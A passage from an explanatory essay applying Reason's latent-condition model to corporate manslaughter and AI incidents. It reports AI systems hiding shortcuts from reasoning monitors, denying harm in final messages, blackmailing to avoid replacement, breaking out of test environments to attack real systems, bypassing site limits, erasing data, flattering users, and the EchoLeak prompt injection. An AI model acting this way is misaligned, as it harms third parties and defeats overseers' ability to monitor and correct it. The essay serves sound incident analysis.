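The department did apologize unreservedly for the consequences of having no policy team of its own for the Post Office until 2018. Ministers had relied for advice on the Shareholder Executive, a body of corporate finance specialists, and its successor. This arrangement was a good example of a latent condition. Several ministers came to suspect that the officials advising them were mostly repeating what the Post Office had told them.

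The word "aligned" is also misleading here, because the defences were not independent. The officials relied on the Post Office's assurances, and ministers relied on the officials. Court judgments reassured both, but the Post Office's lawyers had failed to disclose evidence that would have helped the defendants. One unreliable source weakened several layers at once, much as one mistaken belief disabled three engines on the Eastern flight. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a minister, changed her mind after hearing directly from MPs, who got their information from the people the Post Office had accused.

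### Repairing a weakness or keeping it off the record

The main argument for corporate liability is that it gives managers a reason to fix latent conditions before anyone dies. The threat of a large fine and a manslaughter conviction offsets some of the pressure Reason described to put production before safety.

There is little evidence of how well prosecuting organizations works. Roper reports that Britain's rate of fatal injuries at work fell from 0.84 per 100,000 workers in 2006/07 to about 0.5 five years later. But the rate had been falling since the 1970s, partly because fewer people worked in dangerous industries, and she considers it impossible to isolate the Act's effect. Organizations are also fairly unlikely to be prosecuted, since there were 42 prosecutions in a decade when about 1,450 people died at work.

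Comparing Scotland with England might be a better test of whether prosecutions deter. The same Act applies in both, but RoSPA, an accident-prevention charity, cites trade union research that found no recorded prosecutions in Scotland since 2008. If prosecutions deter, deaths should have fallen faster in England, after allowing for differences in industry. If deaths fell at a similar rate in both, the threat of prosecution alone could still have had an effect.

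The argument against liability is that a written record of a weakness can become evidence. At Lion Steel's trial, prosecutors relied heavily on letters in which insurers, brokers and safety consultants had raised concerns over the six years before the death. A director of the brokers admitted that such warnings are often "hyped up" to get a company's attention. The case could lead managers elsewhere to act on their consultants' letters, but it could also lead them to ask for fewer.

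An invented example shows how the second choice could pay. A firm has a 1% chance of a death in a given year, and a death would lead to a conviction 10% of the time. A survey of latent conditions would allow it to halve the risk of a death, but would also produce a list of hazards that it had not yet repaired. If the list raised the chance of conviction after a death to 30%, the firm's overall risk would change as follows:

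Without the survey: 1% × 10% = 0.10%

With the survey: 0.5% × 30% = 0.15%

The survey would halve the workers' risk of death but make the firm 50% more likely to be convicted. A firm's overall risk of conviction rises whenever a record increases the chance of conviction after a death by a larger factor than the repairs reduce the chance of a death. Such lists often stay unfinished, as they did in the New Zealand hospitals.

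Keeping no records is also dangerous for a company. Stonehurst Estates had no risk assessment or demolition plan for the building that collapsed, which formed part of the case against it. Kingsley Napley therefore advises companies to document their risk assessments and investigate near misses. Companies have the strongest incentive to avoid creating records that the law does not require, such as staff surveys and candid letters from consultants, but these are also among the best ways to find latent conditions.

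The Post Office inquiry provides some evidence that organizations do restrict such information. In 2016 the Post Office's chairman did not share a critical review of its handling of Horizon with the rest of the board or the government. He told the inquiry that the company's chief lawyer had advised him not to, because the review was legally privileged or because someone might obtain it under freedom of information law. The department concluded that the Post Office had regularly used legal privilege to avoid outside scrutiny. The company did not face a manslaughter charge, so the case shows only that fear of disclosure can keep a known problem from people who could correct it.

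The 2026 reform could add to this fear. Slaughter and May note that for most of the offences it covers, prosecutors cannot offer a *deferred prosecution agreement*, under which a company avoids trial by paying a penalty and improving its controls. They suggest this may influence whether companies report their own wrongdoing. Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing how many hazards companies recorded before and after June 2026, but would need independent inspections to tell whether a fall meant fewer hazards or only fewer records.

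## Applying the distinction to AI systems

In most of the accidents described so far, it was easy to say who was at the sharp end: a ship's crew, two mechanics, a nurse setting a pump. It is harder when an AI system does the damage. Suppose a company uses an *agent*, a language model that can run commands and operate other software, to repair its website. An employee types the request and a supervisor approves the agent's plan. The agent then runs a routine test that erases the customer records, because the test and the live site share a database. Replit's coding agent destroyed a customer's data in a similar way in 2025.

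### User, supervisor or model?

The employee started the work but did not run the test, and may not have known about the shared database. The request is therefore closer to a local trigger than to an active failure, though its wording can matter. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported agent accidents as simulations and repeated the harmful steps with one element changed. In 63 of 208 harmful runs, removing the user's request for the harmful step, or the pressure in the request, at least halved the rate of harm.

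A court might prefer to focus on the supervisor, a person who gave approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures that the overseer could not realistically prevent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the same role. In its example, an Uber test car killed a person pushing a bicycle in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the person.

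Agents make supervision harder. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour, its supervisor has an average of 18 seconds to judge each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is. A supervisor who approves a bad action may have made an error, but the pace of review is a latent condition created by whoever set it.

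When a model carries out the act that leads to an accident, an investigator should place it at the sharp end. Reason's terms fit a model imperfectly, because he separated errors from violations by what a person intended, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) avoids this problem by using "cognitive errors" to mean observable flaws in what an agent does, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

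Punishment in the usual sense also makes little sense for AI systems. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, pointed out that jailing one would be pointless. But the old worry that punishment leads people to hide mistakes also applies to training models. Ezell and colleagues cite research on how penalizing models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the cheating. Even without such a penalty, a model's account of events is unreliable. In 77 of the 136 harmful runs that Wang and colleagues recorded for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model's final message omitted or denied the harm.

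### One tendency, two labels

Training can leave a model with a tendency that shows only in some circumstances. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on insecure computer code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour almost eliminated these answers on standard tests, but adding a coding-related *system prompt* (standing instructions that accompany every request) raised the rate to 0.41%.

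Each harmful answer can count as an active failure, since it does immediate damage. The tendency behind the answers is a latent condition. It came from the earlier training and lay dormant until a coding prompt triggered it. In Reason's terms, the tendency is a type and the answers are its tokens. As with the mechanic's missing oil seal, though, the label depends on the event under investigation. Someone investigating the training run would look for an active failure there, such as an engineer loading the wrong data.

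The choice of label affects how developers fix the problem. Those who blame the answer will try to block it with a filter or an extra instruction, while those who blame the tendency behind it will change the data or the rewards and retrain the model.

OpenAI addressed both the latent condition and the active failures when its models began to mention goblins and gremlins too often. According to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request, using a reward that favoured metaphors about creatures. It removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But it had already started training its next model, GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. The command works because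 the instruction blocks individual mentions of creatures without changing the model's trained tendency to produce them.

Retraining is not always the better repair, because it is slow, can have side effects, and in the GPT-4o experiment left a weakness that standard tests missed. A developer who retrains a model should therefore test it again under conditions like those of the original training. Until the new model is ready, a filter at least protects people using the old one.

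### Candidates at each stage

Latent conditions can enter an AI system at any stage of its development. The staffing example below is invented and the others are documented.

| Stage | Possible latent condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data measure the wrong thing | A health-care model used patients' past costs to judge how ill they were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, who spend less on care for the same conditions (Kroll and colleagues) |
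| Reward design | A reward favours a habit nobody wanted | The reward for a "Nerdy" style favoured goblins (OpenAI) |
| Evaluation | The tests leave out the trigger | Standard tests missed what a coding prompt revealed (*Conditional misalignment*) |
| Deployment settings | The agent can reach something it could destroy | Replit's agent worked on a database that the live site also used (Wang and colleagues) |
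| Staffing | Nobody has time to follow up warnings | One employee reviews all reports of odd behaviour, and nobody replaces her when she is on leave |
| Release schedule | Work on a new model starts before anyone understands a fault in the old one | GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the source of the goblins (OpenAI) |

These conditions need not result from bad decisions. The developers of the health-care model worried about bias but did not see that their measure of illness would introduce it.

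The evidence is thinnest for staffing and schedules. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists unclear escalation paths and weak change control among the conditions that affect whether technical failures come to light, but outsiders can rarely check for these. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), experts labeled 41 publicly reported incidents by the system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of failure, and marked 51% of their labels as only "potential". If technical causes are this uncertain from outside, a shortage of testers will be even harder to detect.

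### A framework for investigating agents

Ezell and colleagues drew on methods such as HFACS to propose three kinds of cause:

- *System factors* are properties that stay the same wherever people use the agent: its training data and feedback, its learning methods, its system prompt and its *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use, such as a vague request, a tool with excessive permissions or a web page containing false information.
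- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

Suppose an agent is adding payments to a website. It might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation) or miss that subscribers need regular billing (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision) or leave out error handling (action). Ezell and colleagues place these four kinds of error closest to the incident but trace them to system and contextual factors, much as Reason traced unsafe acts to latent conditions.

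They also list the records an investigator would need. Some belong in the incident report, while developers should keep the more sensitive ones and provide them on request.

| Record | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Extracts without personal information | Everything that went into and came out of each component, including the model's written reasoning |
| System documentation | The exact version and its settings | Training methods and data, test results, and a log of changes to each version |
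| Tools | What each tool does and what access it needs | What the agent tried to do with it, what it returned, and any errors |

These records may not be kept long enough to reveal latent conditions. When the framework appeared, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. That may be enough to reconstruct what an agent did, but a weakness can lie dormant for much longer. The change log is therefore the most valuable record for tracing a latent condition, if the developer keeps it for the life of the model.

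Their worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential information, without the user doing anything. This attack is a *prompt injection*, in which text that an agent reads contains commands from someone else. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after researchers reported it.

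In the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, the system factor was scaffolding that failed to catch the malicious email or the disclosure. The contextual factor was the email's presence in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or may have followed them despite the distinction. These errors would need different fixes, and public information cannot show which one occurred without the logs and the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues later recreated the attack, but none of the models they tested took the harmful step.

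The framework does not cover the blunt end. Its system factors include a badly designed reward but not the schedule that left no time to check it, so it has no equivalent of the top two levels of HFACS. In the Herald of Free Enterprise case, it would cover the missing door lights but not the managers' refusal to install them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, uses the same three kinds of factor and adds an analysis of organizational decisions, citing aviation as the model.

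Another method comes closer to Reason's idea of dormant weaknesses meeting a trigger. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 failures in one agent system over about eight weeks. All of them went unnoticed for a time because every automatic check kept passing. For each failure, the investigators had to identify a trigger, an amplifier that spread the damage and a "concealer" that hid it. They also had to explain why the failure had not happened sooner, by finding which harmless-looking and often long-standing conditions had coincided for the first time.

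### Design out the hazard or change the organization?

Kroll and colleagues dismiss the Swiss cheese model in a single clause, as one "in which failure is assumed to be random". This criticism, like Leveson's complaint about independent defences, applies to the Swiss cheese picture but not to Reason's text. Their larger argument, which also follows Leveson, is that accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as specified. An AI model that passes its tests may therefore still be part of an unsafe system.

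They recommend Leveson's method, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators, and what feedback each controller receives. They search this map for ways the system could reach a hazardous state. The best remedy is to redesign the system so that it cannot reach that state, and the next best is a control that returns it to safety.

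The company whose agent erased its records could redesign the test to use its own temporary database. Wang and colleagues' simulations suggest that this is better than relying on the agent to avoid the danger. When a safe way to do the task was available but the request didn't mention it, the models still caused harm in 67% to 100% of runs. Mentioning it reduced this to between 17% and 60%.

But a company cannot remove some hazards without stopping the agent from doing its job. An agent that answers customers by email has to be able to send email, so it could also leak secrets that way. In such cases the company has to rely on defences, which have their own drawbacks. In the same simulations, requiring a user to confirm actions prevented all harm, but one model completed only 26% of its tasks, compared with 40% when it had no defence.

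The case for redesign rests on published studies of disasters, including Chernobyl, Challenger and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from these studies and match each with a practice in the AI industry. The lessons concern poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, suppression of bad news, trust in safe components, and shifting responsibility onto operators. Most of these are latent conditions under other names, so Kroll and colleagues are closer to Reason than their dismissal suggests. They leave open whether STAMP will work for AI systems, which developers specify largely through examples rather than written rules.

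*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the organization. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" to describe how people come to accept a departure from a safety standard after it repeatedly does no harm. Before the Challenger disaster, for example, engineers saw damage to the booster seals on several flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

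Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms and look for them in AI companies:

- *Production pressure* makes those who urge caution prove that a release is dangerous.
- *False assurance from prior success* treats each uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe.
- *Structural secrecy* keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because departments are separate.
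- *Erosion of independent oversight* leaves a company checking itself, as when Boeing's employees did much of the regulator's certification work on the 737 MAX.

In this account, as in Leveson's account of Bhopal, a dangerous practice can develop through many small approvals and does not require a single "fallible decision". The remedy also differs from redesign, since Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to have the power to halt a release without being overruled by the managers trying to meet the deadline.

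Their evidence is three disasters and an analogy. They concede that the signs they see in AI companies, such as revised safety policies and the departure of safety researchers, could equally come from organizations that are learning. They suggest looking at what preceded each policy change. A change that follows new safety findings points to learning, while a loosening that follows a competitor's move points to normalization. This would be a good test, but they leave it to future work.

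Both papers draw their lessons mainly from organizations that had disasters, so neither shows how often organizations under the same pressures avoid them. Kroll and colleagues give one encouraging example from software. Large internet companies set an "error budget", a limit on how much downtime they will tolerate, and can delay new features when they exceed it. But an outage hurts the company that causes it, and a company has less reason to set such a limit on harm to other people.

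### Where the comparison breaks down

A weakness in a model is present wherever the model is used, whereas a careless mechanic endangers only the aircraft he works on. At the 0.41% rate of harmful answers found in the GPT-4o experiment, a tester who tried 100 such prompts would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no harmful answer. If users sent a million such prompts, they would receive about 4,100 harmful answers. Ordinary software has the same problem. Kroll and colleagues note that one faulty update to a security program in 2024 stopped enough computers to disrupt transport networks and financial markets.

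A model from another company may not provide an independent check. All five models that Wang and colleagues tested caused harm in the same 18 of 108 simulations. If the models had failed independently, the published results imply that all five would have caused harm in at most about two of the same simulations. Some tasks contain traps that catch nearly every current model, much as a single mistaken belief led to the failure of three engines on the Eastern flight. Copying also has an advantage, because a developer can correct every copy it controls with one update, whereas an airline has to retrain its mechanics one by one.

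Tracing a model's behaviour to one decision can also be impossible. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering in 2025, OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused the problem together. This resembles the factory where four managers each removed one safeguard, but an investigator there could at least list the safeguards. Developers train models on mixtures of data in several stages, and what a model learns in one setting can spread to others. For example, the "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, yet such mentions also increased in responses where the reward that encouraged them had never applied. *DebugLM* (2026) proposes tagging each source of data during training so that developers can later trace a behaviour to its source. Like a change log, this helps only if the developer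 sets it up beforehand.

Even the stage of training that caused a behaviour may be unclear. In tests, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes used blackmail to avoid being replaced. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company first suspected that its later training had encouraged this. It now thinks the behaviour came from the initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training failed to suppress it. Nobody decided to teach the model blackmail, but people did choose what to train it on and how to test it. An investigator can still treat those choices as the source of a latent condition, though the link is much looser than the one between a training budget and an untrained operator.

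AI developers have an advantage over accident investigators because they can often run the system again with one factor changed. Nobody could repeat the Herald's voyage with door indicator lights to find out whether the ship would have survived. Wang and colleagues built their simulations for $3.28 each and paired nearly all of them with a *control*, a version without the cause that the original report had blamed. The five models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with that cause present, and in at most 1% of control runs.

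The low figure for the controls is unsurprising, because the researchers designed them so that even a reckless agent should be unable to do the harm. A more informative experiment left the hazard in place and changed only what the agent read. In the simulations that had most often gone wrong, the harm rate was still 83% to 98% when the agent read a note that did not mention the danger. A note of the same length that named the hazard and its consequence cut the rate to 62% or less for every model, and to one run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is much stronger evidence about a cause than an investigator's judgement that a better warning would "probably" have helped.

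Wang and colleagues also found that differences between the simulated situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. This is a good reason to examine an agent's surroundings before blaming the model, but it does not show that training matters little. The five models were all recent, and older or weaker models caused harm in 23 of the simulations that the five had completed safely.

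Reruns are harder for conditions further upstream. Changing a database setting takes minutes, but repeating the full training of a large model is very expensive. As a compromise, developers can train an existing model further. Anthropic did this to study behaviour such as the blackmail, and found that its models improved when it raised the quality of the example answers, and even when it added descriptions of software tools that the examples did not use. Such experiments identify a remedy but not necessarily the original cause.

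The advantage does not extend to the blunt end, because a developer cannot rerun the past year with more testers and a later release date. To find out whether staffing or schedules contributed to a failure, an investigator would need records from before the event and a comparison with similar organizations where nothing went wrong, as others who have applied Reason's work have needed.

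## AI incidents traced to development decisions

Companies rarely release the records an investigator would need to trace an AI system's failure to staffing or management. The National Transportation Safety Board obtained such records after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, because it already had the power to investigate crashes on public roads. Most later AI incidents have had no investigator with comparable powers, and the companies involved have supplied much of the explanation.

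### The Uber crash

A Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The operator in the driving seat was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

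The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Several earlier decisions contributed to these failures.

| Earlier decision | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|
| The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk | The car's data show that it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian |
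| Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode | In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed below 10 mph in the other three |
| Uber reduced the crew from two operators to one in late 2017 | A second person could have noticed the phone |
| Managers rarely checked the video recordings of operators | The recordings would have shown operators using their phones |

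The evidence is strongest for the braking decision, because Volvo could simulate the alternative. Uber made that decision because the two systems' radars and braking commands could conflict. But the decision left the operator as the main defence, and Uber did little to make sure she was watching. A second operator could plausibly have helped, but no simulation can show what that person would have done.

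The NTSB criticized Arizona's oversight of testing as well as the company, and recommended that the federal road safety regulator require developers to submit safety assessments. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Carl Macrae (2022) used the investigation's findings to sort the sources of risk into five kinds: structural, organizational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Epistemic sources concern what people knew or assumed about the system, which HFACS does not treat as a separate level. Macrae's analysis covers only one crash, but it shows how much an outsider can learn from an investigator's published evidence.

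Only the operator was criminally charged. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

### Google's accidental penalty

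Google found a weakness in one of its training runs before it could harm anyone. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning for signs of cheating, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

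According to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 at the start of training the totals would be:

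| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model's unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. Anyone judging the model by the words in its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behavior was getting worse.

This is close to a textbook latent condition. A mistake in training did no immediate harm but weakened a defence, and the weakness could have stayed hidden until a model took a dangerous shortcut that its monitors missed. In 1993 Reason added to his diagram a direct route from upstream decisions to defences, and this mistake is an example of it. It also fits Ramanujam and Goodman's narrower definition of a latent error, because it departed from Google's policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Only the trigger and the accident are missing. The run was small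 and not part of any production model.

Google also had better evidence of cause than most accident investigators. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the conclusion that the penalty was the cause, though there were only two runs and other differences between them might have mattered. To learn how the penalty got into the run and why nobody caught it sooner, an investigator would also need a log of who changed the training code and who checked the changes.

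Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning. The company attributed this to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. By spring 2026, it was also creating training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) faster than its staff and software could check them.

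Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats the repetition as evidence about the company's processes. This inference is reasonable and follows Reason's argument that investigators should look for the general type of failure behind individual failures. Anthropic's response also addressed the general type. In April it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for some kind of problem.

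### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how this happened. In an automated test, the model had to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described the homicide and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

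Sending the tip was the active failure. The test's designers had already let the model act on live websites without knowing which ones it would visit. They had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

Live web access was a but-for cause, since a model working on saved copies of web pages could not have contacted the police. The gap in the instructions is less clearly a but-for cause. A rule against submitting forms would probably have helped, but the model might have broken it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude got around restrictions, for example to reach data that a website offered only for a fee.

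The police dated the tip to 18 July and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In August, Anthropic had written that its work on monitoring had missed evaluations, which probably explains such delays. It watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If reviewers read one transcript in ten, they would miss a single false tip nine times out of ten. The company had also spent August searching for models that had escaped from their test environments, but that category does not include a model that fills in a form on a page it is allowed to visit.

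In *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Southern (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a better response than adding forms to the list of forbidden actions, because it also protects against mistakes that nobody has thought of. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Investigators could also examine the organization's earlier decisions, asking who approved a test on random live pages and whether anyone had considered what those pages might contain.

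### The flattering model

OpenAI traced a 2025 incident to a management decision. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this reward might have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

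Two defences then failed. OpenAI's standard evaluations did not measure flattery, and the update did well in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but managers gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The missing evaluation and the decision to override the testers are documented, but the effect of the new reward is a hypothesis. Outsiders cannot test it, though OpenAI could by training versions of the model that each leave out one change.

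OpenAI could have spotted earlier why the user trial was a poor safeguard. People who enjoy flattery give a flattering model good ratings, so the trial shared a weakness with the reward it was meant to check. Testers who looked at the model's manner instead of its ratings provided a more independent check, but managers discounted their warning.

OpenAI's investigation did not look further back than the decision to release. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. That addresses how managers weigh warnings. To find out whether a deadline had influenced the managers, an investigator would need the release schedule and the messages about it.

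### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The motive matters because it suggests where in development to look for the cause. Agents that go to such lengths to find out how they are being scored may have learned in training that pleasing the scorer is rewarded, whether or not they do the task properly. Protecting the answers better would be the obvious remedy if the agents had sought only the answers.

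An experiment at Anthropic provides some evidence for this explanation. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated scenarios based partly on the OpenAI incident, the model then tended to break out of its test environment and attack simulated outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly.

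The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that rewarded cheating can produce such behaviour, but it does not show that it did so at OpenAI, whose training may have been quite different. The researchers also chose all 80 environments for their flaws, so the experimental model's exposure to flawed environments was concentrated. Anthropic cautions that cheating in training is not the only cause of its own incidents or of other companies'.

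California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which would be a latent condition in Reason's terms.

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends partly on how one describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted that these agents would attack Hugging Face that month, but it was much easier to foresee that an agent rewarded for hacking might attack something outside its test. Reason's distinction between types and tokens applies here, and courts deciding whether harm was foreseeable usually ask about the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happened.

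The court will still have to guard against hindsight bias, and the best protection is evidence from before July, such as earlier escapes, staff warnings or rejected safeguards. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to a real system during an evaluation in January, but this could not have warned OpenAI because Anthropic did not discover it until August.

### Company and outside investigators

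Anthropic began looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed its own, and announced three on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company missed the January incident. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations for those in which a model might have had internet access. The agent missed a set of transcripts, which staff found only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

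In this case, outside review helped even before the reviewers had examined anything, because staff had to assemble complete records for them. The case also shows why the number of incidents a company reports is a poor guide to how many it has had.

All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. An investigator who looked no further could call the incidents a configuration error.

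The open internet connection gave the models an opportunity, but two further pieces of evidence suggest that their willingness to use it was a separate latent condition. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. In separate tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

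Anthropic was fairly critical of its own organization, acknowledging that it relied largely on a single layer of defence and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about training environments as false alarms. Few outsiders could have discovered either fact. But the company also concluded that its internal security was "not a contributing factor" in the July incidents because they happened in a partner's environment. That is true of the systems that protect its own network, but harder to accept if "security" includes checking and monitoring the environments where partners run its models, work that the company said in the same document it had neglected.

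The company also suggested that its heavy spending on checking training environments may have prevented worse incidents. Its experiment makes this plausible, but an outsider would want to see the same test on models from a company that spent less.

Independence from the developer is not always enough. AISI published its own report on the tests of Mythos 5 and had no reason to protect Anthropic, but AISI itself had decided to allow internet access. METR had made none of the decisions in the OpenAI or Anthropic cases, but an evaluator without legal powers depends on the developer for access. The NTSB was independent and had the power to demand evidence, which helps explain why its account of the Uber crash covers supervision, crew numbers and regulation as well as the software.

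### Which decisions can outsiders examine?

Outsiders can check some development decisions much more easily than others.

| Decision | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|
| What to tell the model | The system prompt and the test instructions |
| What the model can reach | Network settings and activity logs |
| What training rewards | Training records, and ideally the means to repeat part of the training |
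| Whether to release it | Test results, testers' comments and the messages in which managers discussed them |
| How many people check warnings | Staffing records and the backlog of unresolved warnings |

The instructions given to a model are the easiest development decision to examine. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues cite the company's statement that someone had changed the system prompt to direct Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Anyone with the old and new prompts could compare the answers they produce. Staffing decisions are the hardest to examine, because testing a model can't show how many people were reviewing warnings.

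Public incident databases contain little about the development decisions behind AI incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that because reporting is voluntary, the databases usually omit sensitive records such as a model's reasoning. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the Anthropic cases to misconfigured test environments and dates them from April to July. It omits the January incident, and a researcher coding the entry would find a technical cause but nothing about the pressure on the people checking training environments.

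California's lawsuit could reveal more, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. The possibility of such an order also gives companies a reason to write less down, as it does in corporate manslaughter cases.

### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for a first report: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for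 a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Signatories also agree to analyze the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

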